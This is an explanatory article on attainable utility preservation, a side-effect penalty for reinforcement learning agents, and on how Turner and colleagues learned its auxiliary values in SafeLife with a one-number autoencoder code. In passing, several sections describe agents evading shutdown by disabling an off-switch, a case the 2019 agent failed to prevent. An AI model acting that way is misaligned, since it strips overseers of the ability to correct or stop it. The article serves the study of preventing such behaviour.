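# Learning auxiliary value functions for impact penalties in high-dimensional environments

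## The penalty, and why a table of values cannot supply it in large environments

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) discourages side effects in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require and that the designers would not want. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase to finish the floor sooner. AUP does not require the designers to anticipate everything the robot could break. It subtracts from the task reward a penalty for changing the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, which are unrelated to the task and which a computer can generate at random.

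*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested the method in gridworlds, toy environments a few squares across, where a table could store the agent's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied it to SafeLife, a family of far larger, randomly generated game levels, and replaced the table with neural networks.

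### States, actions and values

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state $s$, which describes it fully. The agent takes an action $a$, the environment moves to a new state (sometimes partly by chance), and the agent receives a reward $R(s,a)$. Later rewards count for less, because a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The gridworld experiments used $\gamma = 0.996$ by default, so a reward lost half its weight if it was about 173 steps away. In SafeLife, $\gamma$ was 0.97, and a reward lost half its weight at about 23 steps.

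A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The optimal value of a state, also called its attainable utility, is the highest expected total discounted reward that any policy can achieve from that state. The optimal Q-function, $Q^*(s,a)$, gives the expected total discounted reward if an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterward.

AUP also needs the agent to have an action that does nothing, called the no-op and written $\varnothing$. The method compares every other action against it.

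### The AUP reward

The designer supplies the task reward $R$ and a set of $n$ auxiliary rewards. Each auxiliary reward has its own auxiliary Q-function $Q_i$, the estimated discounted auxiliary reward obtainable after taking a given action in a given state. The agent then trains on

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\right|$$

The penalty is the average amount by which the action changes the auxiliary values relative to the no-op, multiplied by the penalty weight $\lambda$. The no-op itself therefore always has a penalty of zero.

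Suppose a robot stands three steps from a mat and two steps from a vase on a table, with the edge of the tablecloth in reach. The first auxiliary reward is 1 for every time step spent on the mat, and the second is 1 for every time step spent beside an intact vase. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, collecting 1 per step forever gives a discounted return of 10, and each step of delay multiplies that by 0.9. If the robot waits one step and then walks to the mat, it arrives after four steps, so $Q_1(s,\varnothing) = 10 \times 0.9^4 = 6.56$. If it waits one step and then walks to the vase, it arrives after three, so $Q_2(s,\varnothing) = 7.29$. A step towards the mat takes the robot away from the vase and swaps the two values. Pulling the cloth smashes the vase and leaves the robot where it was.

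| Action | Task reward | $Q_1$ | $Q_2$ | Average change from no-op | AUP reward at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0 | 6.56 | 7.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Step towards the mat | 0.1 | 7.29 | 6.56 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Pull the cloth | 0.3 | 6.56 | 0 | 3.65 | −0.06 |

Pulling the cloth is the best choice on task reward alone, but the penalty makes the harmless step better. A trained agent adds up such rewards over its whole future, but a single step is enough to show how the penalty works. The harmless step is penalized too, so the robot does best by standing still when $\lambda$ is above about 0.14. Below about 0.07, pulling the cloth is still the best choice.

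The harmless step receives a smaller penalty because it can be undone. Suppose the agent can certainly get from one state to another and back, in at most $k$ steps each way, and the auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues proved in 2020 that the two states' optimal values then differ by at most $(1-\gamma^{k})/(1-\gamma)$, because at worst the agent earns nothing on the way back and then carries on as before. This bound equals 1 for a move that one further step can undo. It does not apply to an irreversible change, which can shift an auxiliary value by as much as 33 when $\gamma = 0.97$.

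Because it uses an absolute value, the formula penalizes an agent for becoming better able to achieve auxiliary goals, as well as for becoming less able. Turner and colleagues justified this in 2019 by considering how an agent might respond to human correction. An agent about to be shut down would raise nearly all its auxiliary values by evading shutdown, and a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage this.

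The 2019 formula differed only in that it divided the summed changes by the sum of the no-op values $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, which made the penalty insensitive to the units of the auxiliary rewards. In those gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and took every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty for reaching it was exactly $\lambda$. An agent with a task reward of 1 therefore stopped going to the goal once $\lambda$ exceeded 1. The 2020 formula does not divide by this sum, so an auxiliary reward that is ten times larger contributes ten times as much to the penalty, and a sensible $\lambda$ depends on how large the auxiliary values are.

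### Tables of values in the gridworlds

The 2019 agent learned its auxiliary Q-functions by tabular Q-learning. The agent keeps one number for each pair of state and action. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$, it updates the entry for each auxiliary reward $R_i$:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left[R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\right]$$

The bracket is the difference between the old entry and a new estimate, which combines the reward just received with the highest entry in the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that difference to close, and with the default $\alpha = 1$ the new estimate replaces the old entry. Each move updates the tables for all the auxiliary rewards, so adding more of them requires no extra experience.

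The program generated each auxiliary reward by drawing an independent random number between 0 and 1 for every state. It used 30 auxiliary rewards per trial by default, but Turner and colleagues found that five were enough. They took this as evidence for the idea behind the method, that the optimal values of most reward functions rise and fall together. Otherwise, one would expect to draw an enormous number of random rewards before finding one that protected the right thing.

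This was practical because the levels were tiny. In his post *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner estimated that one of them had about 19 states. With five actions, each auxiliary reward needed a table of 95 entries, and the agent had 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps to fill it. It explored at random for the first 4,000 episodes and mostly followed its current best policy for the rest. Even so, performance in the Options level, where the agent has to get past a crate without wedging it in a corner, fell as $\gamma$ approached 1. The explanation given was that the auxiliary Q-functions took more experience to learn.

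This agent avoided the side effect in four of the five levels. It failed in Correction, where the agent is shut down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch. With an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch immediately is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the default discount, while doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 249. The penalty therefore measures a change of only 1, even though the agent would have been shut down if it had kept doing nothing. A version with a perfect model of the level passed because it could look several no-ops ahead. The SafeLife agents had no such model and used the one-step comparison, so their penalty also largely misses changes that the best auxiliary policy would make a moment later.

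### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of living and dead cells that changes by fixed rules, without players. At each time step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours (out of eight) comes alive, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and every other cell stays the same. Some patterns stay still under these rules, some oscillate, and some grow chaotically from a tiny disturbance. According to Partnership on AI's *Introducing SafeLife*, the developers built SafeLife because earlier hand-made test environments were so small that an agent could easily overfit to them, and because side effects in those environments tended to be isolated and simple.

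SafeLife adds an agent to the grid. The project's documentation, *Safety benchmarks for reinforcement learning*, lists nine actions: move in one of four directions, create or destroy a living cell in one of four directions, or do nothing. The agent also prevents the eight cells around it from coming alive or dying, so it can disrupt a moving pattern by walking up to it. The edges of the grid wrap around. In the 2020 experiments, the agent saw a 25 × 25 window of cells centred on itself. On the published benchmark's 26 × 26 boards, such a window would leave out only one row and one column.

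There are walls, crates that the agent can push, and trees, which are living cells that never die. In the "append" tasks the agent earns reward by building gray living cells on blue squares, and in the "prune" tasks by removing red cells. Once it has done enough, it can leave through an exit. Green cells don't affect the task reward, but they are often fragile and tend to be in the way. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow living cells at random in the squares around them. Turner and colleagues used four tasks in 2020: append-still-easy, append-still (with more green cells), prune-still-easy, and append-spawn, the only one with spawners.

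The side effect score measures how far the final green cells differ from where they would have been without the agent. It is a Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, which is the smallest weighted total of changes that turns one configuration into the other. Wainwright and Eckersley give moving a cell one square a weight of about 0.2, moving it five squares about 0.76, and no move more than 1, which is also the weight of a cell appearing or vanishing. Because chance and chaos make any single final board arbitrary, their measure averages over 1,000 successive boards after the episode ends, once with the agent's interference and once without. A score of zero is perfect. As a rule of thumb, disturbing one green pattern adds 4, which is consistent with losing all four cells of a 2 × 2 block, a common stable pattern.

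Wainwright and Eckersley used the score only for testing, because an agent trained with a penalty for damaging green cells would not learn to avoid side effects in general. They also tried a cruder training penalty, a fixed amount for every cell that differs from its starting value. On boards where nothing moves by itself, this reduced the damage, though the agent did somewhat worse at the task. It backfired on boards with spawners. On their prune-spawn benchmark, a moderate penalty reduced damage to green patterns only from 0.28 to 0.23 of the maximum, while disruption of the yellow patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent had learned to destroy the spawners before they could change the board. AUP compares acting with not acting from the present moment, so it does not penalize changes that happen by themselves.

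### Where the table gives out

Turner and colleagues estimate that the gridworlds have dozens of states and SafeLife has billions. Turner's earlier post guessed millions per level, but a table would fail at either figure. With nine actions, a billion states would need nine billion table entries for each auxiliary reward. A large computer could store that many, but the agent could never fill them in. It trained for five million steps, so it could visit at most half a percent of a billion states, and Q-learning must update an entry many times before its value is reliable. In levels with spawners, nearly every state the agent visits is new to it, as Wainwright and Eckersley pointed out. A new level also has new states, for which the old table has no entries.

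Rival penalties were even harder to scale. The best known at the time was relative reachability, from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018). It penalizes the agent for the average drop in how easily it can reach every state, compared with having done nothing. Computing it exactly requires the reachability of each state from every state, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states. A level with 19 states has 361 pairs, and one with a billion states has a billion billion. Krakovna and colleagues called the exact measure intractable beyond gridworlds and suggested using a set of representative states. Turner and his co-authors said in 2020 that they knew of a team trying to train reachability-preserving agents in SafeLife, and that even append-still-easy had proved far too hard. They gave no figures, and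 their second-hand report does not prove that the approach cannot work.

AUP needs one Q-function per auxiliary reward and no calculations over pairs of states, so its inventors expected it to scale better. When a table would be too large, the standard solution is a neural network that estimates the values from an observation. The network can estimate values for boards it has never seen if similar boards have similar values.

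The random rewards of 2019 prevent the network from generalizing across similar states. Each state's reward is drawn independently, so two boards that differ in a single cell have unrelated rewards, and observing a thousand rewards doesn't help the network predict the next one. Any of the millions of states in a level could have the highest reward, as Turner noted in the post, and the agent can find that state only by visiting it. Learning the auxiliary Q-function would take an extreme amount of experience, and until the agent had gathered it, the penalty would consist mostly of estimation error.

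Turner also worried about how many auxiliary rewards a large environment would need. On one interpretation of the gridworld results, AUP works by roughly preserving access to states. If so, a handful of random rewards is enough for a level with 19 states, but a level with a billion might need vastly more, each with its own network to train. The Options gridworld, which had significantly more states than the others, had already shown the largest drop in performance when there were few auxiliary rewards.

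The original method is still criticized for depending on auxiliary Q-functions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists this first among the method's three key limitations, followed by the lack of a principled way to choose $\lambda$ and the lack of a formal guarantee on how often the agent does harm. The 2020 method addressed the dependence by keeping the formula and changing the auxiliary reward, which it computed from the observation with a small trained encoder so that a network would have something regular to learn.

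## Turning observations into an auxiliary reward

The encoder learns from pictures of the game, which the agent collects during its first 100,000 steps by picking each of its nine actions with equal probability. Turner and colleagues divided these steps evenly among the levels of the curriculum, the fixed set of randomly generated levels on which an agent trains. Each level contributes 12,500 pictures in the default curriculum of eight levels, and 3,125 in a curriculum of 32. In append-spawn, where the agents practised on append-still-easy levels before they met any spawners, the encoder learned from both tasks. The random steps make up 2% of the agent's five million training steps.

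Each picture is a rendered screen of 350 × 350 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 367,500 numbers. It covers the agent's 25 × 25 window, so each cell takes up 14 × 14 pixels. The program shrinks the picture by average pooling, which replaces each block of pixels with its mean. The paper does not give the block size. The program also converts the colours to intensities, which leaves one brightness value per pixel. The auxiliary reward depends on these pictures, while the rest of the learning uses SafeLife's internal representation of the board.

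A random agent probably sees a narrow range of situations. It moves on four steps out of nine, in random directions, so after 100 steps on open ground it is typically about seven cells from where it started. It spends another four creating or destroying cells next to it. The pictures should therefore include many disturbed patterns near the starting point, but few completed tasks.

### Compressing a screen into one number

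An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a few numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder is trained to reconstruct the picture from them. The pictures don't need labels because the decoder's output is compared with the original. The latent dimension, $Z$, is the number of latent variables per picture. Turner and colleagues set it to 1 by default, so the decoder had to reconstruct the whole screen from a single number.

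They used a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each latent variable. During training, the decoder receives a random draw $z$ from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. For a picture $x$ and one latent variable, the two networks learn to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - D_{\text{KL}}\left(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\right)$$

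The first term measures reconstruction and is high when the decoder, given $z$, assigns a high probability to the original picture. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal distribution. Here it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. It is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every picture, but then the latent variable carries no information. A precise, unusual code such as $\mu = 2$, $\sigma = 0.1$ has a divergence of about 3.8, so using it improves the objective only if it raises the first term by more than that.

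The random draw makes the code smooth. The decoder cannot distinguish two codes that are closer together than the scale of the noise, so its reconstructions are most accurate when nearby codes represent similar pictures. Two boards that differ in one cell will usually get almost the same code, and therefore almost the same auxiliary reward. The independent random rewards used in 2019 lacked this smoothness. When a reviewer asked why the method needed an autoencoder, Turner and his co-authors answered that the encoder provided enough structure for the agent to learn the auxiliary Q-function quickly.

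### What the continuous Bernoulli corrects

The reconstruction term requires a formula for the probability of each pixel. If every pixel were either black (0) or white (1), the decoder could output a probability $p$ of white, and the probability of the value $x$ would be $p^x(1-p)^{1-x}$. This is the Bernoulli distribution. People who train variational autoencoders have often used the same formula for gray pixels, where $x$ can be any value between 0 and 1.

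The formula is not a valid probability density for gray pixels, because its total over all values of $x$ is less than 1:

$$\int_0^1 p^x(1-p)^{1-x}\,dx = \frac{2p-1}{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The total is 0.5 in the limit as $p \to 0.5$, 0.36 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.21 at $p = 0.99$. The uncorrected formula therefore understates the density of a pixel by a factor of 2 when the decoder outputs $p = 0.5$, and by a factor of almost 5 when it outputs $p = 0.99$, which is nearly white. Because the error depends on the decoder's output, ignoring it biases training.

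The continuous Bernoulli distribution, which Turner and colleagues took from *The Continuous Bernoulli* (Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham, 2019), divides the formula by this total. SafeLife screens contain many shades of gray after average pooling and conversion to intensities, so the correction applies to them. Turner and colleagues did not report a comparison with an ordinary variational autoencoder, so it's unclear how much the correction helped AUP.

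The encoder has six hidden layers of 128 to 512 units each and trains on batches of 64 images. The text of the 2020 paper gives 100 passes through the collected images (about 156,000 updates), but its table of settings gives 50 (about 78,000). Anyone repeating the experiment from the paper alone has to choose between them. After training, the encoder stays fixed and the decoder is no longer used.

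### From the code to a reward

With $Z = 1$, the auxiliary reward at each step is the encoder's output for the current screen, $E(s)$. A network then learns the auxiliary Q-function for this reward. In the slides for their conference talk, Turner and colleagues describe this as learning a goal in the environment without supervision. No one chooses the goal, and it may not correspond to anything a person could name.

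A variational encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the paper does not specify whether the reward is the mean or a random draw. Both give the same optimal Q-function, because the noise in a draw averages to zero and the optimal Q-function depends only on the expected reward. But random draws would make the Q-function slower to learn, and the extra error would end up in the penalty.

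When $Z$ is greater than 1, the encoder outputs a vector, but the reward must be a single number. Turner and colleagues used a weighted sum of the latent variables, with each weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and then held fixed. The reward is thus a random linear functional of the latent vector, $R_i(s) = \phi_i \cdot E(s)$, where $\phi_i \in (0,1)^Z$ is the vector of weights.

Suppose that $Z = 3$ and that destroying a green pattern changes the latent vector as in this made-up example:

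| Screen | Latent vector | Reward with weights (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) | Reward with weights (0.9, 0.1, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern intact | (0.8, −1.2, 0.5) | −0.72 | 0.95 |
| Pattern destroyed | (0.8, −0.2, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.77 |

For the intact pattern, the first reward is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.72. Destroying the pattern raises the first reward by 0.74 and lowers the other by 0.18. AUP penalizes changes in both directions, so either reward could protect the pattern, but the first protects it more strongly because it happens to put a large weight on the second latent variable.

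The penalty compares Q-values, which add up rewards over time. If the screen kept its new code forever, whatever the agent did next, the change of 0.74 would shift the auxiliary value by $0.74 \times 0.97/0.03$, or about 24. The other reward's value would shift by about 6. In a real level, the agent keeps moving and can partly offset the change, so the shifts would usually be smaller.

The factor of 0.97 appears because the reward at each step depends on the screen before the action. That reward is the same for every action, so it cancels out of the penalty, which comes entirely from later screens. A reader proposed setting the discount factor to zero to test whether the encoder or the Q-function matters more, but Turner pointed out that the penalty would then vanish. Another test could drop the Q-function and penalize the difference between the code of the next screen and the code that would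 have followed a no-op. Turner and colleagues did not report such an experiment.

Turner and his collaborators tried a larger code before settling on a single latent variable. *Attainable Utility Preservation* describes that earlier version, which used 16 latent variables and one random linear functional. Turner later listed as an open question why one latent variable was enough, since he would have expected more features to make the reward easier to learn.

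### The parts that chance decides

The training objective does not determine the sign of the code. If every latent value is negated and the decoder reverses the change, the reconstructed images stay the same. The divergence term also stays the same, because the standard normal distribution is symmetric around zero. The sign that results from training therefore depends on the networks' random initial weights, but it changes what the agent is rewarded for. If $E$ happened to be higher for crowded screens, an agent maximizing $E$ would fill the board with living cells, while one maximizing $-E$ would clear it.

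Flipping the sign of the auxiliary reward can change the penalty for the same action by a factor of 33. Suppose the agent can destroy a pattern but cannot rebuild it, and that $E$ is 1 while the pattern stands and 0 afterwards. Under $E$, doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step forever, a discounted total of 33.3 at $\gamma = 0.97$, while destroying the pattern leaves only the current step's reward of 1. The auxiliary value changes by 32.3. Under $-E$, the best auxiliary policy is to destroy the pattern as soon as possible. Destroying it now gives a value of −1 and waiting one step first gives −1.97, so the auxiliary value changes by only 0.97. With a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty for destroying the pattern is 3.2 under $E$ and 0.1 under $-E$.

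For the same reason, the 2019 agent's penalty failed to stop it from disabling its off-switch. Using both $E$ and $-E$ as auxiliary rewards would remove the dependence on the sign, but would require training a second Q-function.

Larger values of $Z$ don't fix this, because the weights are all positive. With three latent variables, the weights have eight possible combinations of signs, and the method draws from only one of them. It can draw a goal that raises one latent variable and lowers another only if the encoder has reversed one of them by chance.

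The scale of the code is less arbitrary. Doubling $E$ has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$, but the divergence term limits the scale by pulling the codes towards a standard normal distribution, whose standard deviation is 1. It does this only for pictures from the random phase, and a trained agent may reach screens with more extreme codes.

The linear functional changes the scale again. If the latent variables were independent and each had a standard deviation of 1, the weighted sum would typically have a size of $\sqrt{Z/3}$. Rewards from 64 latent variables would then be four times as large as rewards from 4, and the penalty would grow in proportion if $\lambda$ stayed the same. But a variational autoencoder often leaves some latent variables unused, so the growth may be smaller.

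Turner and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the random weight also applies when $Z = 1$. Their main text uses the encoder's output directly, while the appendix describes drawing weights for every auxiliary reward, without exception. A single weight between 0 and 1 would halve the penalty on average but would not change the goal, because it only rescales the reward. Drawing several weights for one latent variable therefore produces the same goal at different scales.

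Adding a constant $c$ to the reward usually has no effect. If the level never ends, every auxiliary value rises by $c/(1-\gamma)$ and the difference between any two actions stays the same. But the constant can change that difference if an action affects when the episode ends. At $\gamma = 0.97$, an agent that stays in the level forever collects a discounted total of $33.3c$ from the constant, while one that steps through the exit collects only $c$, so the difference can shift by as much as $32.3c$. In SafeLife, finishing the task opens an exit, so the arbitrary zero point of the code can affect how heavily AUP penalizes the agent for leaving.

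### Projection-based AUP

To test whether the autoencoder was necessary, Turner and colleagues also trained agents without one. In projection-based AUP (AUP-proj), the auxiliary reward is a weighted sum of the pixels in the downsampled picture. Each pixel has a random weight between 0 and 1, which is set at the start of training and stays fixed. With no autoencoder to train, the agent skips the random phase and has 100,000 more steps to learn the task.

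This reward is also smooth, since changing one pixel changes the sum by at most that pixel's weight. But because all the weights are positive, a brighter screen nearly always gives a higher reward. Each weight is 0.5 on average, so the reward equals half the total brightness plus a random part. If a picture had 625 pixels, one per cell, and they all brightened by the same small amount, the brightness part would change about 43 times as much as the random part typically would. The random part matters much more when only one cell changes.

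The random part also depends on the agent's position. The window is centred on the agent, so when the agent moves one cell, every object on the screen shifts and gets a different weight. A sum of so many positive terms tends to be large, which may be why the paper's table of settings lists a $\lambda$ of 0.001 for this condition and 0.1 for encoder-based AUP. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

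Neither condition's reward carries information about which changes are harmful, but the two weigh the parts of the screen differently. The projection gives each pixel a random weight regardless of how often it changes, while the encoder is trained to reduce each training screen to the single number most useful for reconstructing it.

### The task reward as the auxiliary reward

At the suggestion of a reviewer of their paper, Turner and colleagues tried using the task reward, which designers already have, as the auxiliary reward instead of generating a new one. The resulting agents achieved about the same return and caused about as many side effects as agents trained without a penalty using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that trained most of the agents in the paper. They explained that the changes in attainable task reward did not correlate with side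 effects.

If the agent destroys a green pattern during an append task, it can still build just as many gray cells, so its attainable task reward hardly changes and a penalty based on that reward is close to zero. Such a penalty would help only where the damage also interfered with the task, and an agent with no penalty already has a reason to avoid that damage.

They reported this result in one sentence, without figures, but it limits a broader claim in the paper, that AUP works to varying degrees for a wide range of uninformative reward functions. The auxiliary reward can be meaningless, but its attainable value has to change with things that the task reward ignores. There is some reason to expect that a code trained to reconstruct the whole screen will vary with the green cells.

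### What the compression can lose

That reason may be weak. A 2 × 2 green block fills four of the 625 cells in the window, or 0.6% of the picture, and the reconstruction term gives those cells no extra weight. Moving the agent by one cell shifts the entire picture, and switching to another level changes nearly all of it. A one-number encoding might therefore mostly reflect which of the eight levels the agent is in. If it reflected nothing else, the reward would be constant throughout an episode and would cancel out of the penalty except when the agent leaves the level. Turner and colleagues suspected a related problem, that one latent variable might be too few to encode all the levels properly in larger curricula.

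Converting the images to intensities discards hue before they reach the encoder, so two kinds of cell that differ in colour but have the same average brightness become hard to tell apart. Colour matters here because the side effect score counts only green cells. Turner and colleagues did not report how well the decoder reconstructed the screens, or whether it reproduced the green patterns.

A reader put the general form of this objection to Turner. If the autoencoder misses a small detail, changing that detail will barely affect the auxiliary Q-values, even if the change matters a great deal to people. The reader's example was an agent killing one person in a world with many people. Turner replied that he didn't understand what the autoencoder was doing well enough to make a specific prediction, though he expected smaller changes in attainable value to be harder to detect. He thought distance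 would be a bigger problem. A robot that has a large effect on something a mile away might never see the result, so the effect might not appear in any of its auxiliary values.

The Q-function can make up for part of the loss because it estimates future codes as well as the next one. In the Game of Life, a single missing cell can set off a disturbance that spreads across the board, and the code may change on later screens even if it didn't change at first. But the disturbance has to grow quickly, because at $\gamma = 0.97$ a difference in reward 100 steps away is discounted to less than 5% of its value. A small, still pattern that simply disappears never produces a larger difference for the encoder to detect.

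Designers can also add auxiliary rewards for the things they most want to protect. In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner imagined training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets, keeping the Q-function from each task. An AUP agent with a new, more ambitious task could use these as its auxiliary Q-functions, and would receive penalties for disturbing the vases, making a mess or interfering with the equipment. This would protect details that a general-purpose encoder might lose. But designers would have to think of the vases in advance, which AUP was supposed to make unnecessary.

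### Random exploration outside a game

In SafeLife, taking 100,000 random actions uses only computing time. A reviewer of Turner and colleagues' paper objected that training a penalty on a long period of random exploration may be impractical in more realistic environments, and asked them to discuss this. A robot acting randomly in a real factory could break the equipment the penalty is meant to protect. It might also spend the whole period in one corner, so its encoder would learn nothing about the rest of the building.

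In their reply to the reviewers, they did not address random exploration directly. They acknowledge in the published discussion that an agent can still make damaging mistakes during training, because AUP only constrains the policy the agent eventually learns. They also mention robotics tasks where engineers can train in a simulator and transfer the result to a real machine. That would make the random phase harmless, provided that the simulator contains the things the robot could break and renders them well enough for an encoder trained on simulated images to work on real ones.

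Projection-based AUP avoids the random phase, but this removes only a small part of the problem. In both conditions, the agent then spends a million steps, ten times as long as the random phase, learning to maximize the auxiliary reward with no penalty for side effects. An agent that is getting better at pursuing an arbitrary goal could do more damage than one that acts at random. A different reviewer asked how the amount of exploration affects the auxiliary rewards. This also remains an open question, because Turner and colleagues used 100,000 random steps throughout.

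## Training the auxiliary Q-function and then the penalised agent

The AUP penalty compares long-run values, but the encoder supplies only a reward for the current screen. Turner and colleagues therefore first learned an auxiliary Q-function by training an auxiliary agent for a million steps to collect the encoder's reward. They then trained a new agent on the SafeLife task, with a penalty calculated from that Q-function. Both agents used PPO, with one change for the auxiliary agent.

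### Proximal policy optimization

PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), usually trains two neural networks. The policy network takes a state and outputs a probability for each action. The value network outputs a single number, $V(s)$, which estimates the total discounted reward the agent will collect from state $s$ if it follows its current policy. The agent plays for a while, PPO uses the recorded steps to adjust both networks, and the agent plays again with the new policy.

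The value network provides the standard for judging each action. If a step leads from $s$ to $s'$ and earns a reward of $r$, PPO calculates

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

which is positive when the step turned out better than the value network expected. Adding the discounted $\delta$ values of the steps that followed gives an estimate of the action's advantage, $A$. (The setting that controls how much the later steps count is also written λ. It was 0.95 in the SafeLife experiments and has nothing to do with the penalty weight.) PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

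A large adjustment based on a few recorded steps can ruin a policy, so PPO restrains it. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The policy network learns to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right]$$

where "clip" replaces any $\rho$ outside the range with the nearest value inside it. Turner and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.2$. If a good action had a probability of 0.5, the objective stops improving once the new probability reaches 0.6. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$, and −0.39 with no restraint on the size of the adjustment.

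The objective can also include an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy so that the agent keeps trying different actions. In SafeLife, this bonus had a weight of 0.1 for agents learning the task and 0.01 for the auxiliary agent.

### Learning the auxiliary Q-function

The penalty compares the values of different actions, but an ordinary value network gives only the value of the current state, $V(s)$. Using it to compare actions would require a simulator to show where each one leads. Turner and colleagues replaced the value network with a Q-network, which has one output for each of the nine actions. A single pass gives both $Q(s,a)$ and $Q(s,\varnothing)$.

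The Q-network has three hidden layers. It takes SafeLife's internal representation of the board as input and predicts future encoder outputs. This input is more detailed than the encoder's.

Like a table, a Q-network can learn from the Bellman target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted highest value in the next state. Suppose the encoder outputs a reward of 0.4 for the current screen, the highest of the nine outputs for the next state is 12.5, and the discount factor is 0.97. The target is 0.4 + 0.97 × 12.5 = 12.53. If the network's output for the chosen action was 12.1, training moves it slightly towards 12.53. This update would change only one entry in a table, but the network's weights affect its outputs for every board, so the estimates for similar boards move too.

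Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives this target for the gridworld agent. For SafeLife, he and his co-authors wrote only that they had changed PPO's value function to a Q-function. A reviewer of their submission had complained that it left out the details of the model and the full training objective. The published text still doesn't specify whether the target used the best next action or the one the auxiliary agent went on to choose. Using the chosen action would estimate the value of that agent's own policy, including its mistakes, instead of the optimal value in the AUP formula.

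The discount factor of 0.97 implies a horizon of about 33 steps, since $1/(1-\gamma) = 33.3$. The first 33 steps account for 63% of the value of a constant reward. This horizon is short compared with a SafeLife episode, which Wainwright and Eckersley cut off at 1,000 steps.

The researchers who set SafeLife's defaults chose a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.97$ because of the task reward. In SafeLife 1.0, the agent earns three points for each new living cell on a blue square and loses them if the cell dies. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, these gains and losses tend to cancel out, and the agent struggles to learn from exploring. When $\gamma$ is much lower, the agent guards its points too closely. It can get stuck beside a pattern that would collapse if it left, because its presence keeps the surrounding cells from dying. A value of 0.97 reduced both problems. Turner and colleagues mostly kept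 SafeLife's default settings, so the horizon of their penalty is a compromise made for a different reward.

### Why the penalty needs a long horizon

The penalty vanishes at $\gamma = 0$ because the auxiliary reward for the current screen cancels out. Replying to the reader who had suggested this setting, Turner added that a reward defined on both states and actions would leave some penalty, but this penalty would be random noise because it would not reflect how the environment behaves.

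Even if the penalty did not vanish, a short horizon would make it a poor measure of harm. Suppose that the auxiliary reward is 1 per step while the board stays as it is, and that two different actions would each reduce this to 0.8. The auxiliary agent can undo one of the changes on its next step, but can never undo the other. The reversible change costs $0.2\gamma$ and the permanent one costs $0.2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$:

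| Discount factor | Gap for the reversible change | Gap for the permanent change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.97 | 0.19 | 6.47 | 33 |

In this example the ratio equals the horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.1$, a penalty strong enough to prevent the permanent change would suppress the harmless one almost as strongly. Turner saw something similar in the gridworlds, where low discount factors led to large penalties for just moving, because the auxiliary values depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings.

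### Training on the penalized reward

After the auxiliary agent finishes training, the Q-network stays frozen. A new PPO agent, with its own policy network and an ordinary value network, then trains for 3.9 million steps. By default there is one auxiliary reward, so the average in the AUP formula reduces to a single absolute difference, $|Q_1(s,a) - Q_1(s,\varnothing)|$.

The gridworld agent updated the AUP Q-function and the auxiliary ones on every move, so it did not need separate training phases. Turner's thesis includes a proof that the AUP reward and its Q-function converge under this form of Q-learning. Q-learning can use steps the agent took while pursuing another goal, but PPO learns from the actions of the policy it is currently training. An agent filling in blue squares would therefore generate poor data for learning to maximize the encoder's output.

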